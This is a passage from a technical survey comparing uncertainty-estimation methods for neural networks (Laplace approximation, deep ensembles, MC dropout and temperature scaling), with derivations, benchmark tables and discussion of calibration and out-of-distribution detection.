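Confidence falls to chance level only if the variance grows faster than $d^2$. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) achieve this in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* by adding to each logit a random term with mean zero and variance that grows like $d^3$.

It corresponds to infinitely many extra ReLU units spread evenly outwards from the origin, each with a tiny random weight. In one dimension, a unit that switches on at position $c$ contributes a variance proportional to $(x-c)^2$ at any point $x$ beyond it. Adding up all the units between 0 and $x$ gives

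$$\int_0^x (x-c)^2\,dc = \frac{x^3}{3}.$$

Inputs further from the origin activate more units. The method centres and scales the training data so that it lies near the origin, where the extra variance is negligible.

In the example with $v_1 = 4$, adding a variance of $0.1d^3$ reduces confidence to 0.85 at $d = 100$, 0.65 at $d = 1{,}000$ and 0.55 at $d = 10{,}000$. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that, for any number of classes $K$, every probability tends to $1/K$. The proof relies on linearisation and on the multi-class version of the approximate formula above.

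To help with unfamiliar images of ordinary size, they also added such units to the hidden layers. They set the confidence threshold to accept 95% of familiar images and averaged the results over five sets of unfamiliar ones. For a digit network, the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted fell from 24.8% with the plain last-layer Laplace approximation to 3.9%. For CIFAR-10, the share hardly changed, from 29.8% to 29.6%. Tuning the added variance on noise images reduced it to 24.2% but made calibration on ordinary images slightly worse.

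### Choosing the prior precision

The covariance is the inverse of curvature plus $\lambda$, so the prior matters most where the data supply little curvature. A training example contributes curvature in proportion to $p(1-p)$, which almost vanishes once the network is nearly certain of the label. Take one last-layer weight whose feature equals 1 in all 10,000 training examples:

| Confidence on training examples | Curvature from the data | Variance with $\lambda = 100$ | Variance with $\lambda = 1$ |
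|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 900 | 0.0010 | 0.0011 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 |
| 0.9999 | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.50 |

The choice of $\lambda$ makes little difference in the first row but a fifty-fold difference in the last. Long training brings networks closer to the case in the last row, so the prior has the most influence on the networks that most need correcting.

Weight decay already implies a value of $\lambda$, but developers usually choose a new one after training. A very large $\lambda$ leaves the trained network's predictions almost unchanged, while a very small one makes predictions too uncertain even on familiar inputs. One option is to choose the $\lambda$ that minimises log loss on held-out data. Like temperature scaling, this uses only familiar inputs, and Kristiadi and colleagues found that predictions were still overconfident on unfamiliar ones. They therefore added a term to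 the objective that rewards uncertainty on noise images.

Another option needs no held-out data. It maximises the marginal likelihood, the denominator in Bayes' rule, which the Gaussian makes easy to approximate for $D$ weights:

$$p(\text{data}) \approx p(\text{data} \mid \hat{w})\;p(\hat{w})\;(2\pi)^{D/2}\sqrt{\det \Sigma}.$$

A prior that is too narrow gives the trained weights a low density $p(\hat{w})$, and so does one that is too wide, because it spreads its probability over many weight settings that the data rule out. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) cautions that for deep networks the Laplace estimate only approximates the true marginal likelihood.

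The same prior can also produce different uncertainties for networks that compute the same function. The logit $w_2\max(0, w_1x)$ is the same function for $w_1 = w_2 = 1$ as for $w_1 = 10$ and $w_2 = 0.1$. If the prior dominates and gives every weight the same variance, the variance of the linearised logit is proportional to $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, which is 2 in the first case and about 100 in the second. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) reports that this dependence on parameterisation can make the method unstable in practice.

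Researchers also disagree about how heavily the data should count. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) varies the network's weights in only a few directions of high curvature, and compares the usual summed loss with the mean loss per example. The summed loss made the variance shrink as data accumulated, while the mean loss gave calibrated intervals. But the mean loss in effect counts the whole training set as one example, so more data of the same kind no longer reduce uncertainty, a property for which critics also fault MC dropout.

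### *Laplace Redux*

In 2021, the Laplace approximation was less popular than deep ensembles, partly because researchers assumed it needed a lot of computation and was hard to implement. Daxberger and colleagues responded with a software library and a broad set of experiments. By default, the library varies only the last layer's weights, uses KFAC and the GGN matrix, tunes the prior by marginal likelihood and predicts with the formula above. When applied to a network that was already trained, the last-layer version usually did better than the version that varies all the weights, because it underfitted less.

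The tests ran a medium-sized CIFAR-10 network on house numbers, indoor and outdoor scenes, and CIFAR-100. The robust version in the table replaces the GGN matrix with one built from gradients computed with the actual training labels.

| Method | Confidence on unfamiliar images | AUROC | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 76.1% | 92.1% | 11 MB |
| Laplace, default | 69.0% | 92.2% | 12 MB |
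| Laplace, robust version | 55.7% | 92.4% | not reported |
| Deep ensemble of five | 65.4% | 94.0% | 55 MB |

The robust version lowered confidence more than the ensemble did, but the ensemble separated familiar from unfamiliar images better. The Laplace approximation mainly lowered confidence in general here. It added almost nothing to prediction time, whereas the ensemble and the other methods took at least twice as long as a single network.

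On ordinary test images, the default version had the lowest ECE of the methods compared and kept the trained network's accuracy. The robust version was best on corrupted images but slightly less well calibrated on ordinary ones. Daxberger and colleagues also tested five datasets with real-world shifts, such as tissue images from new hospitals and reviews by new customers. On these, the Laplace approximation was much better calibrated than the trained network and about as well calibrated as ensembles and temperature scaling. Temperature scaling is simpler, so these results are a weak argument for preferring the Laplace approximation when calibration is the only aim.

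### Work since 2025

Recent research tries to vary more of the network without the underfitting. *Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Tensor Network Kernel Machines* (2026) describes a method, proposed by Miani and colleagues in 2025, that samples only in the null space of the Hessian, without storing the matrix. The null space consists of the directions with no curvature. Small moves in these directions leave the fit to the training data almost unchanged but can still alter predictions on other inputs, where the network should be uncertain.

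Linearised predictions are also starting to need less computation for models with many outputs. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection*, work with a detector for self-driving cars that describes each object by nine numbers. Exact linearisation needs a backward pass through the network for each number, which means 450 passes for 50 objects. They instead draw $k$ random directions from the Gaussian, move the weights a tiny step in each, and record how the outputs change. This takes $k+1$ forward passes however many objects there are. With 20 directions, sampling error typically puts each estimated variance off by about a third.

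Software has also improved, with libraries such as *laplax* (2025) for networks written in JAX. Chun, Park and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evidential Transformation Network* that the method is still hard to use on large pretrained networks because of the computation needed to estimate the Hessian. They instead train a small module to rescale the logits separately for each input, and report better uncertainty estimates than other methods that leave the pretrained network unchanged.

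The last-layer approximation, like last-layer dropout, gives a small variance to unfamiliar inputs that activate the final features only weakly, and more computation will not fix this. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, avoid the problem in robot controllers by measuring how far an input's features are from those of the training examples. Their score approaches its maximum when the input's features are far from those of every training example, but it works only if the network gives unfamiliar inputs different features from familiar ones.

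### Only one mode

Even when the curvature is accurate, the Gaussian describes only the area around a single solution. It does not account for different solutions that fit the data equally well and that another training run might have reached. Daxberger and colleagues argue that using one mode may be less limiting than it seems, since even nearby weights can produce varied predictions, and they cite their own results as support. Gillis and Trappenberg nevertheless conclude in their survey that methods covering several modes consistently give the strongest uncertainty estimates.

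*Multi-modal Laplace-based sampling* (2026) extends the approach to posteriors with several peaks, but the only neural network it tests has one hidden layer of two neurons. For realistic networks, the practical way to cover more peaks is to train the network several times and place a Gaussian around each result. This takes as much training as a deep ensemble, and results from Jordahn and colleagues suggest that the Gaussians add little benefit once the ensemble is large.

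## Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble trains several networks of the same design from different random starts and averages their predicted probabilities, which lets it cover several modes. It is easy to implement but multiplies the computation. The networks, or members, learn different functions, but researchers disagree about how much averaging them improves on a single larger network. The averaged prediction can still become certain far from the training data.

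### The recipe

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed the method as a simpler alternative to Bayesian networks:

1. Choose a training loss that is a proper scoring rule. Cross-entropy already is one, so most classifiers need no change.
2. Give $M$ copies of the network different random weights.
3. Train each copy separately on the whole training set, with the examples in a different random order.
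4. For a new input, average the $M$ sets of probabilities.

Older ensembles, such as those of decision trees, often train each member on a random resample of the data so that the members differ. A resample of the same size contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made their networks' predictions worse. Random initial weights and random ordering of the training data made the members differ enough.

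The original recipe also had an optional step, adversarial training. For each training input $x$, it adds a second input

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x\,\text{loss}),$$

with the same label. Every pixel moves by a small amount $\epsilon$, about 1% of its range, in the direction that raises the loss. Training on both inputs smooths the probabilities around each example. This improved results on handwritten digits at every ensemble size. On house numbers it helped a single network slightly, but the benefit faded as the ensemble grew, and later users mostly dropped the step.

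On ImageNet, without adversarial training, the results were:

| Networks | Error rate | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 |

Five networks gave 88% of the improvement in log loss that ten gave, close to the 89% that a simple calculation predicts. The variance of an average of $M$ independent draws falls as $1/M$, so $M$ networks should provide roughly $1 - 1/M$ of the gain from an infinite ensemble, which is 80% for five and 90% for ten. Five is the recommended default and still the usual choice.

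An ensemble of $M$ networks takes $M$ times as much computation to train and run as one network, and $M$ times as much memory to store, although its members can run in parallel. Each member also needs more training whenever the model changes. In the robot controllers that Keller and colleagues studied, every extra member needs its own pretraining and then more training each time new demonstrations arrive.

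Variants that need less compute include snapshot ensembles, which save several versions of a network during one training run, and BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights. Gillis and Trappenberg report that snapshots usually stay near one mode and cite a 2026 study that found BatchEnsemble's members nearly identical in their predictions.

### Different runs, different functions

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, tested whether separate training runs learn different functions. The weights of two separately trained networks were almost unrelated, but this is weak evidence because renumbering a network's hidden units also changes its weights without changing the function. They therefore compared predictions, counting how often two networks chose different classes for the same test image.

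For comparison, they drew samples from around a single trained network, using dropout, steps in random directions, and two kinds of Gaussian fitted to weights from late in training. Some samples were far from the trained weights but still made similar predictions. The samples disagreed more only when they were also less accurate, whereas separately trained networks disagreed strongly without losing accuracy. The difference was larger on harder datasets and with more powerful networks.

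They also showed house numbers to networks trained on CIFAR-10 and measured disagreement by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when all the networks give the same probabilities:

| Source of the networks | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Separate training runs | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one network | 0.155 |
| Different stages of one training run | 0.153 |
| Gaussian with some correlations between weights | 0.087 |
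| Gaussian with independent weights | 0.034 |

This is only indirect evidence about the Laplace approximation, because the width of these Gaussians comes from how the weights moved during training, whereas the Laplace approximation uses the curvature of the loss.

Separately trained networks still make many of the same mistakes. If two networks were each 90% accurate on ten classes and made independent errors, they would disagree on about 19% of images. In every comparison, Fort and colleagues found less disagreement than independent errors would produce.

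Paths of low loss can also connect the modes. A straight line between the weights of two trained networks crosses a region of high loss, but a curved path can avoid it. Along such a path, accuracy stays fairly constant while the predictions gradually change. This agrees with the earlier Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) experiment, in which a single run found varied networks.

### Is an ensemble Bayesian?

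Lakshminarayanan and colleagues called their method non-Bayesian. Bayesian averaging accounts for uncertainty about which network is right, on the assumption that one of them is. An ensemble combines networks, which may work better when none of them is right.

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argue that deep ensembles approximate the Bayesian average. The members share an architecture and a loss, so with enough data they should converge to one function, as a Bayesian average would. Moreover, the goal is to compute the averaged prediction, which does not require faithful samples from the posterior. In an ensemble of only five networks, a second network from the same mode adds little to the average, while one from a new mode may change it substantially.

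They tested this on a one-dimensional regression problem, small enough for 200 HMC runs to give a nearly exact answer. In the gaps between clusters of data, an ensemble of 50 networks was about as uncertain as the HMC average, while a mean-field approximation was extremely overconfident. Adding networks brought the ensemble closer to the HMC result, but drawing more samples from the mean-field approximation hardly helped. These results support their argument well, but they come from one toy problem and a comparison with only one competing method.

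The main objection is that the share of runs that reach a mode need not match that mode's posterior probability. Suppose one mode has 90% of the posterior probability and its networks give class A a probability of 0.9, while a second mode has the other 10% and its networks give A a probability of 0.1. The Bayesian average is 0.82, but if random starts lead to the two modes equally often, a large ensemble gives 0.5. Each member is also at or near the peak of its mode, so the ensemble leaves out the variation around that peak.

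Gillis and Trappenberg describe one answer, anchored ensembles, in which the training penalty pulls each member's weights toward a separate random draw from the prior instead of toward zero. This makes the ensemble approximate the posterior. A closer match does not always improve predictions, however. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which matches the posterior more closely, did much worse than an ordinary ensemble on corrupted images. The dispute therefore matters most for anyone who wants to use the members' disagreement as a measure of posterior uncertainty.

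### Pushing the members apart

Repulsive ensembles, such as those of D'Angelo and Fortuin, train the members together and add a term that pushes them apart. If $q(w)$ is the density of members around the weights $w$, each member moves in the direction

$$\nabla \ln p(w \mid D) - \nabla \ln q(w).$$

The first term pulls a member toward weights with higher posterior density, and the second pushes it away from regions crowded with other members. The two cancel everywhere only when $q$ equals the posterior. Suppose a single weight has a standard normal posterior, and the members are normally distributed around zero with variance $s^2$. The pull is $-w$ and the push is $w/s^2$, so they balance at $s^2 = 1$. Without the push, every member would end up at zero.

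A few ensemble members can give only a crude estimate of $q$ over millions of weights. Members with very different weights can also compute the same function, so some versions push the members' predictions apart rather than their weights.

Training ensemble members to disagree can make ensembles of large networks worse. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) trained 574 ensembles with four different loss terms that could encourage or discourage disagreement. Encouraging it improved 73% of the ensembles of small networks, but worsened 61% of the ensembles of large networks and made no significant difference to another 29%. In an ensemble of three ResNets on ImageNet, the strongest encouragement lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 70.2%.

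They argue that large networks are already right and confident about most images, so they can disagree more only if some of them get worse. If three members each give the true class a probability of 0.99, the ensemble's log loss is 0.01. Lowering one of them to 0.60 reduces the average to 0.86 and raises the loss to 0.15. In the experiments, most of the extra disagreement fell on images that an ordinary ensemble classified correctly, rather than on those it got wrong, where it could have helped.

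Abe and colleagues also mixed networks of different designs. For members of equal quality, a mixed ensemble was slightly better than a uniform one, but using stronger members helped far more, even though they disagree less. The researchers did not test methods that push apart weights or internal features, so the results don't rule out every repulsive ensemble. The results also cover only ordinary labels. In neuro-symbolic predictors, members can agree on the label while disagreeing about the concepts, and some methods encourage this.

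### One larger network can match an ensemble

An ensemble of four networks has four times as many weights as one member, so a fair comparison should include a single larger network. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) compares an ensemble of four ResNets with one network of similar design that is four times as wide. Both had a Brier score (summed over the classes) of 0.084 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 0.210 on a newer set collected in the same way. They also improved on a single small network for largely the same images, with a correlation between the two sets of improvements of 0.81 on the ordinary images and 0.76 on the newer ones.

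The study also tested whether ensembles are unusually robust to shift. Among single networks, performance on ordinary images largely predicts performance on shifted ones. Ensembles followed the same trend for accuracy, log loss and the Brier score, and they were no better calibrated under shift than single networks with similar calibration on ordinary images. An ensemble is therefore more robust than its members, but apparently no more robust than an equally good single network.

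Disagreement between an ensemble's members provided less information than researchers had assumed. If uncertainty is defined as $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, an ensemble's uncertainty is exactly the average uncertainty of its members plus the variance between them. In the earlier example of three networks that gave "7" probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.10, the total is 0.43, of which 0.07 is the members' average uncertainty and 0.35 is their disagreement (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding).

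Abe and colleagues found that the variance among ensemble members' predictions was higher on shifted images, as expected. But when they compared ordinary and shifted images on which the members were equally uncertain, the variance was almost the same. Exact Bayesian inference on a test problem did give higher variance away from the data after a similar adjustment, so they advise against treating ensemble members as true posterior samples. The shifted images still belonged to the original classes, however, so this experiment provides little evidence about objects of unknown classes.

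Ensembles are still useful because training the same network several times and averaging the predictions reliably improves on a single copy, and it can be hard to train one network to match an ensemble.

### Wide members disagree less

If a larger network can replace an ensemble, averaging should help less when the ensemble's members are larger. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, proved a version of this for random-feature regression. In these models, the hidden layer's random weights stay fixed and training sets only the output weights. With more hidden units than training examples, each model can fit the data exactly.

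Under mild conditions and without a penalty on the weights, averaging infinitely many such models gives the same predictions as a single infinitely wide model. The variance between members is therefore the expected squared difference between one member's prediction and the infinitely wide model's. It measures how much a prediction would change with more hidden units, not with more data.

A special case, in which the features follow a Gaussian distribution, shows the effect of width. With $D$ hidden units and $N$ training examples, the variance at an input $x$ is

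$$\frac{C\,r^2(x)}{D - N - 1},$$

where $C$ depends only on the training data and the type of features, and $r^2(x)$ is the variance that an exact Bayesian method would report for the infinitely wide model. With six examples, going from 200 to 2,000 units divides the disagreement by about ten, although the data and the Bayesian variance are unchanged. MC dropout has a similar flaw, since its spread also shrinks when a developer adds units.

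In this special case, disagreement is proportional to the Bayesian variance, so it still ranks inputs correctly. With more realistic ReLU features, Dern and colleagues found that the two could vary quite differently across inputs. Their proofs do not cover classifiers or networks that learn their own features. In experiments on house prices, though, ensembles of ordinary neural networks had about the same error as single networks with the same total number of weights.

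Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, found a similar decline in classifiers. He trained ensembles of ten networks on handwritten digits and made the members progressively wider. Accuracy hardly changed, but the mutual information between the label and the choice of member fell on both digits and pictures of clothing. The AUROC for telling clothing from digits still rose slightly, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Kirsch notes that another study of such networks found a marked deterioration when they were trained on CIFAR-10.

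He proposes that a wide network already averages over many internal parts, so an ensemble of wide networks resembles an ensemble of ensembles. To check this, he extracted ten smaller networks from one wide network by selecting different subsets of its weights. They disagreed about as much as ten separately trained wide networks did. This is consistent with his explanation but doesn't prove it. Either way, low disagreement between large networks is weak evidence that the data determine the answer.

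### The vote share far from the data

Averaging does not remove the overconfidence of ReLU networks far from the training data. As an input moves away from the data, each member's probability for its predicted class approaches 1, so the ensemble's probability for any class approaches the fraction of members that predict it. If four of five members predict class A, the ensemble's confidence approaches 0.8, and if all five do, it approaches 1.

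Suppose there are two classes and, at scale $a$, the five members' logit gaps in favour of A are $0.5a$, $0.4a$, $0.3a$, $0.2a$ and $-0.1a$. In the unanimous case, the last gap is $+0.1a$ instead.

| Scale $a$ | Probability of A, four votes to one | Probability of A, unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.80 | above 0.9999 |

With two classes and five members, the ensemble's confidence can only converge to 0.6, 0.8 or 1. Temperature scaling cannot change these limits or the limit for a single network.

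Ensemble members can also all agree by chance. If separate training runs are equally likely to prefer either class in some direction, five members all agree with probability $2 \times (1/2)^5$, or about 6%, and the ensemble is then certain when its predicted probability should be 0.5. If 90% of runs prefer the same class, five members all agree 59% of the time. With ten members, these figures fall to 0.2% and 35%.

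The last-layer Laplace approximation, by contrast, keeps two-class confidence below a fixed limit in every direction of input space. Applying it to each member would also give the ensemble a fixed limit, because the averaged prediction cannot be more confident than the most confident member.

Ensemble members can also agree on a wrong answer for unfamiliar inputs of ordinary size. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained an ensemble on digits and tested it on letters, the members agreed most about "I", which looks like a 1. More networks trained on the same digits would probably make the same mistake.

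## How the three methods compare on ordinary classifiers

None of the three methods is best on every measure. On familiar data, a single network with temperature scaling usually does about as well as MC dropout and the Laplace approximation, and only deep ensembles do clearly better. Deep ensembles have also usually been the best calibrated under distribution shift, but a recent regression study found an ensemble badly overconfident on ordinary held-out data. The largest comparisons date from 2019 and 2020, and the newer ones are smaller and have less consistent results.

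### Calibration as shift increases

The standard reference is still the 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues. They compared an ordinary network, with and without temperature scaling, to MC dropout, an ensemble of ten networks and several mean-field methods. They did not test the Laplace approximation. Their data included distorted photographs and digits, news articles, and a dataset of 37 million online advertisements.

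On photographs, every method had a low ECE when the distortion was slight and got worse as the distortion increased. Ensembles were the most accurate throughout and had the lowest ECE under strong distortion. MC dropout consistently did better than temperature scaling, which did better than no correction. Applying dropout only before the last layer was worse than no correction on both distorted photographs and house numbers.

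The results on other data were less uniform. Ovadia and colleagues simulated shift in the advertisements by replacing a growing share of the categorical values with random ones. Ensembles had the best Brier score at most levels of shift, but MC dropout did better once more than 60% of the values were random. Temperature scaling was worse than no correction on this data. On rotated and displaced digits, a mean-field method did best under strong shift despite having the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits. It was no longer the best on harder datasets, so rankings on digits don't reliably predict rankings on other tasks.

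In the news test, the networks learned ten topics and then received articles on ten others. Only the ensemble was consistently more uncertain about the new topics.

Ovadia and colleagues also checked whether the ensemble did better only because it was larger. They doubled the number of filters in the single networks and saw no improvement under medium or strong shift. But doubling the filters makes a convolutional network only about four times as large, well short of the ensemble's ten networks. Abe and colleagues, by contrast, found that a single wide network matched an ensemble of four, but their network was four times as wide as one member and so roughly sixteen times as large. Neither study compared a single network with an ensemble of the same total size, so they don't settle how much of the advantage under shift comes from size alone.

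The 2019 comparison also applied temperature scaling only to a single network, not to the ensemble or MC dropout. Gillis and Trappenberg cite work from 2021 in which the ensemble's advantage narrowed once its members were properly calibrated.

### Why every method needs its own temperature

Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, showed that comparing methods without temperature scaling can put them in almost any order. For example, the earlier two-class network with 90% accuracy and a logit gap of 5 has a test loss of 0.507, while a network that is right 88% of the time, always with a confidence of 0.88, has a loss of 0.367. After temperature scaling, the first network's loss falls to 0.325 and the second's stays at 0.367.

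In one ImageNet experiment, giving each member of an ensemble a differently cropped or flipped copy of the test image raised accuracy but made log loss worse. With temperature scaling, log loss was better than for the plain ensemble. The altered copies had worsened the ensemble's calibration, which had hidden the improvement.

Fitting a temperature requires labelled data that the final score does not use. Ashukha and colleagues split the test set in half, fitted the temperature on each half, measured log loss on the other half, and averaged the results over five random splits. They recommend this calibrated log loss as the main measure for familiar data.

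Under this measure, the differences between methods shrank. For three of the four network designs trained on CIFAR images, an ordinary network usually matched MC dropout, the Laplace approximation with KFAC and a mean-field method. Much of the apparent benefit of these methods had come from a better default temperature. Ensembles also had a better default temperature than single networks, but temperature scaling still improved them.

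Ashukha and colleagues also object to the common use of AUROC to compare how well methods identify their own errors. This AUROC treats a model's wrong predictions as one class and its right predictions as the other. Two models make different mistakes, so their scores come from different classification problems and are not comparable. The objection does not apply to detecting unfamiliar inputs, because every model is tested on separating the same two sets.

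### How many networks each method is worth

Ashukha and colleagues compared all methods on one scale, the deep ensemble equivalent, which is the number of networks a deep ensemble would need to match a method's calibrated log loss. In the ImageNet results given earlier, the log loss was 0.959 for one network and 0.867 for two. A method that reached 0.913, halfway between them, would have a deep ensemble equivalent of 1.5, even if it averaged 50 passes.

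MC dropout, KFAC Laplace and the mean-field method came last on this scale. Methods that build a distribution from several points late in one training run did better, but also stopped improving as they averaged more samples. Ashukha and colleagues conclude that, for many popular methods, averaging dozens of predictions works only as well as averaging a few separately trained networks.

Snapshot ensembles were the main exception. On CIFAR images, their equivalent size kept growing almost in proportion to the number of snapshots, which suggests that they reached several modes. Gillis and Trappenberg place them near a single mode and rate them well below deep ensembles, but inferred that rating mainly from the method's design. On ImageNet, snapshot ensembles stopped improving, which Ashukha and colleagues attribute to poorly chosen training settings. They also needed a much longer training run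 than a single network.

The scale largely tracks accuracy, since calibrated log loss had a correlation of more than 0.95 with accuracy across the models tested. An ensemble therefore ranks first largely because it makes fewer mistakes, and its probabilities may be no better calibrated than those of a temperature-scaled network. All of these results come from images similar to the training data, so they don't conflict with the advantage that Ovadia and colleagues found for MC dropout under shift.

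### Separating data uncertainty from model uncertainty

A single temperature-scaled network gives no estimate of model uncertainty, so averaging would have a clear advantage if it could separate model uncertainty from data uncertainty. The evidence that it can is poor. According to Hoarau, a 2024 benchmark by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, found strong correlations between the two estimates, which agrees with the experiments that Kirchhof and colleagues cite. If both estimates rank inputs in nearly the same order, a user can't tell from them whether more training data would help. Ray and Srivastava cite a 2022 comparison in which ensembles separated the two better than MC dropout did, but even the best of several methods may not separate them reliably.

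Hoarau proposes a test of model uncertainty estimates. It groups inputs for which each member gives similar predictions, then compares the variance between members with their mean squared distance from the true frequency. Suppose three networks give a group of images probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 for some class. The variance is 0.027. If 70% of the images belong to the class, the mean squared distance is also 0.027 and the networks pass. If only 50% do, the mean squared distance is 0.067 and the error, the difference between the two, is 0.04.

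On CIFAR-10, MC dropout, deep ensembles and the Laplace approximation all had errors between 0.00 and 0.01. These figures look better than they are because the error is the square of the gap between the average prediction and the true frequency (in the example, 0.2 squared), so an error of 0.01 corresponds to a gap of 0.1. The test was also easy to pass. In each task, small networks had to decide whether a compressed image belonged to one particular class out of ten, and their accuracy was 88% to 92%, while always answering "no" would give 90%.

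Passing the test does not show that disagreement measures a lack of knowledge. Three identical networks that gave a probability of 0.7 would pass if 70% of the images belonged to the class, even if another training run would have given 0.3. The results therefore give little reason to prefer any of the three methods.

### Recent tests on images

Chun and colleagues (2026) compared all three methods with a single network on CIFAR-10. They used the area under the precision–recall curve to measure how well each one separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones. A perfect score is 100%, as with AUROC, but guessing scores the share of test images that are familiar. If they used the full test sets, that share is 50% when the unfamiliar images come from CIFAR-100 and about 28% when they are house numbers.

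| Method | Accuracy | House numbers, by confidence | CIFAR-100, by confidence | House numbers, by mutual information | CIFAR-100, by mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 88.0% | 73.3% | 79.1% | none | none |
| MC dropout | 87.1% | 68.4% | 74.1% | 72.4% | 78.1% |
| Laplace | 89.1% | 77.2% | 85.0% | 75.7% | 84.6% |
| Deep ensemble | 90.7% | 83.7% | 85.8% | 26.7% | 48.7% |

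The ensemble was best when judged by confidence, and MC dropout was worse than a single network. But the ensemble's mutual information, which measures disagreement between its members, did no better than guessing. This is hard to reconcile with Fort and colleagues, who found that separately trained CIFAR-10 networks disagreed strongly on images of house numbers. The ensemble's members may not have been truly separate here, because each method adapted a network that had already been trained on 95% of the training images.

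Chun and colleagues' ImageNet results are even less informative about the three methods. Adapting a pretrained network to a small set of images greatly reduced its accuracy, to 46% for a single network and 27% for the ensemble. Their own method, which leaves the pretrained network unchanged, reached 80%. A fair test on large pretrained models would need to preserve their accuracy.

Ray and Srivastava compared ten methods, including MC dropout and temperature scaling but neither deep ensembles nor the Laplace approximation. Their own model, VOLTA, drops several loss terms from an earlier design and keeps only cross-entropy and temperature scaling. VOLTA had the lowest ECE on CIFAR-10, but it used features from a network pretrained on 1.28 million photographs, while the other methods trained a small network from scratch. The paper also gives inconsistent ECEs for MC dropout, 0.0185 in one place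 and above 0.04 in another. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that a simple loss with temperature scaling beats MC dropout. MC dropout was better at separating CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 84% against 80% for VOLTA.

### A crash simulation that reversed the ranking

Chavare (2026) found a case in which MC dropout gave much safer uncertainty estimates than an ensemble. The task was a regression in which the bumper-beam transformer had to predict how far one point on the beam moves at 101 moments during a crash. The data came from 90 runs of a physics simulator that differed only in the thickness of two steel parts. Chavare trained on 85 runs and tested on five.

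Each method gave a band of two standard deviations on either side of its average prediction. If the predicted distributions are normal and well calibrated, about 95% of the true values should fall inside the band.

| | MC dropout, learned rates | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 4.5% | 2.9% |
| True values inside the band | 100% | 42% |
| Average width of the band | 13.8 mm | 7.7 mm |
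| Training runs | 1 | 10 |

The ensemble was more accurate but badly overconfident. Nine of its ten members had learned almost the same function, with the same systematic error. In two of the test runs they agreed so closely that the uncertainty band was 2 to 4 mm wide and contained 5% and 6% of the true values. In the other three runs, one poorly trained member widened the band, which raised coverage to between 65% and 67%.

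Averaging cannot correct shared mistakes of this kind. They are probably more likely when a task is smooth and has few inputs, because separate training runs then tend to reach the same solution.

The success of MC dropout is less certain. Its coverage of 100% is above the target, so the bands may have been too wide. Their average width varied only between 12.6 and 15.3 mm from run to run, and the narrowest band came from a run with above-average error, so a band of fixed width might have done nearly as well. Chavare's results come from five test runs and one measured point, so they show that the usual ranking can fail, but not how often.

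### The comparison in one table

Gillis and Trappenberg's 2026 survey rates deep ensembles high for both calibration and detection of unfamiliar inputs, MC dropout medium for both, and the last-layer Laplace approximation medium for calibration and low for detection. But the survey defines "high" as comparable to deep ensembles, so the ensembles' top rating is partly a result of that definition. The ratings for ensembles and MC dropout are also based largely on work by Ovadia and colleagues.

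The table below also includes a temperature-scaled network and draws on the other evidence. A "firm" result follows from how the method works or has several studies that agree on it. A "moderate" result rests on one large study or a few smaller ones, and a "weak" result rests on a single limited study or on conflicting findings.

| | Single network, temperature-scaled | MC dropout | Laplace, last layer | Deep ensemble of five |
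|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | One run, plus fitting one number (firm) | One run with dropout (firm) | One run, plus estimating the curvature (firm) | Five runs (firm) |
| Prediction | One pass (firm) | Usually 10 to 100 passes (firm) | Little more than one pass (firm) | Five passes (firm) |
| Calibration on familiar data | Good (firm) | Similar, if also scaled (moderate) | Similar, if also scaled (moderate) | Good if also scaled, with the best log loss (firm) |
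| Calibration under shift | Good only for mild shift (firm) | Better than temperature scaling, worse than ensembles (moderate) | Similar to temperature scaling and ensembles (weak) | Usually best, with exceptions (moderate) |
| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | Little better than no correction (moderate) | Sometimes worse than a single network (weak) | Slightly better than a single network (moderate) | Usually best when judged by confidence (moderate) |

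The Laplace approximation has a weak rating under shift because there is little independent evidence. The favourable results come mainly from Daxberger and colleagues, who developed the software for the method.

### How much temperature scaling already achieves

On data similar to the training set, temperature scaling corrects most of the miscalibration that can be corrected. In Guo and colleagues' experiment with a ResNet on CIFAR-100, it reduced ECE by 92%, which left little for averaging predictions to improve. A deep ensemble still has a lower log loss because it makes fewer mistakes.

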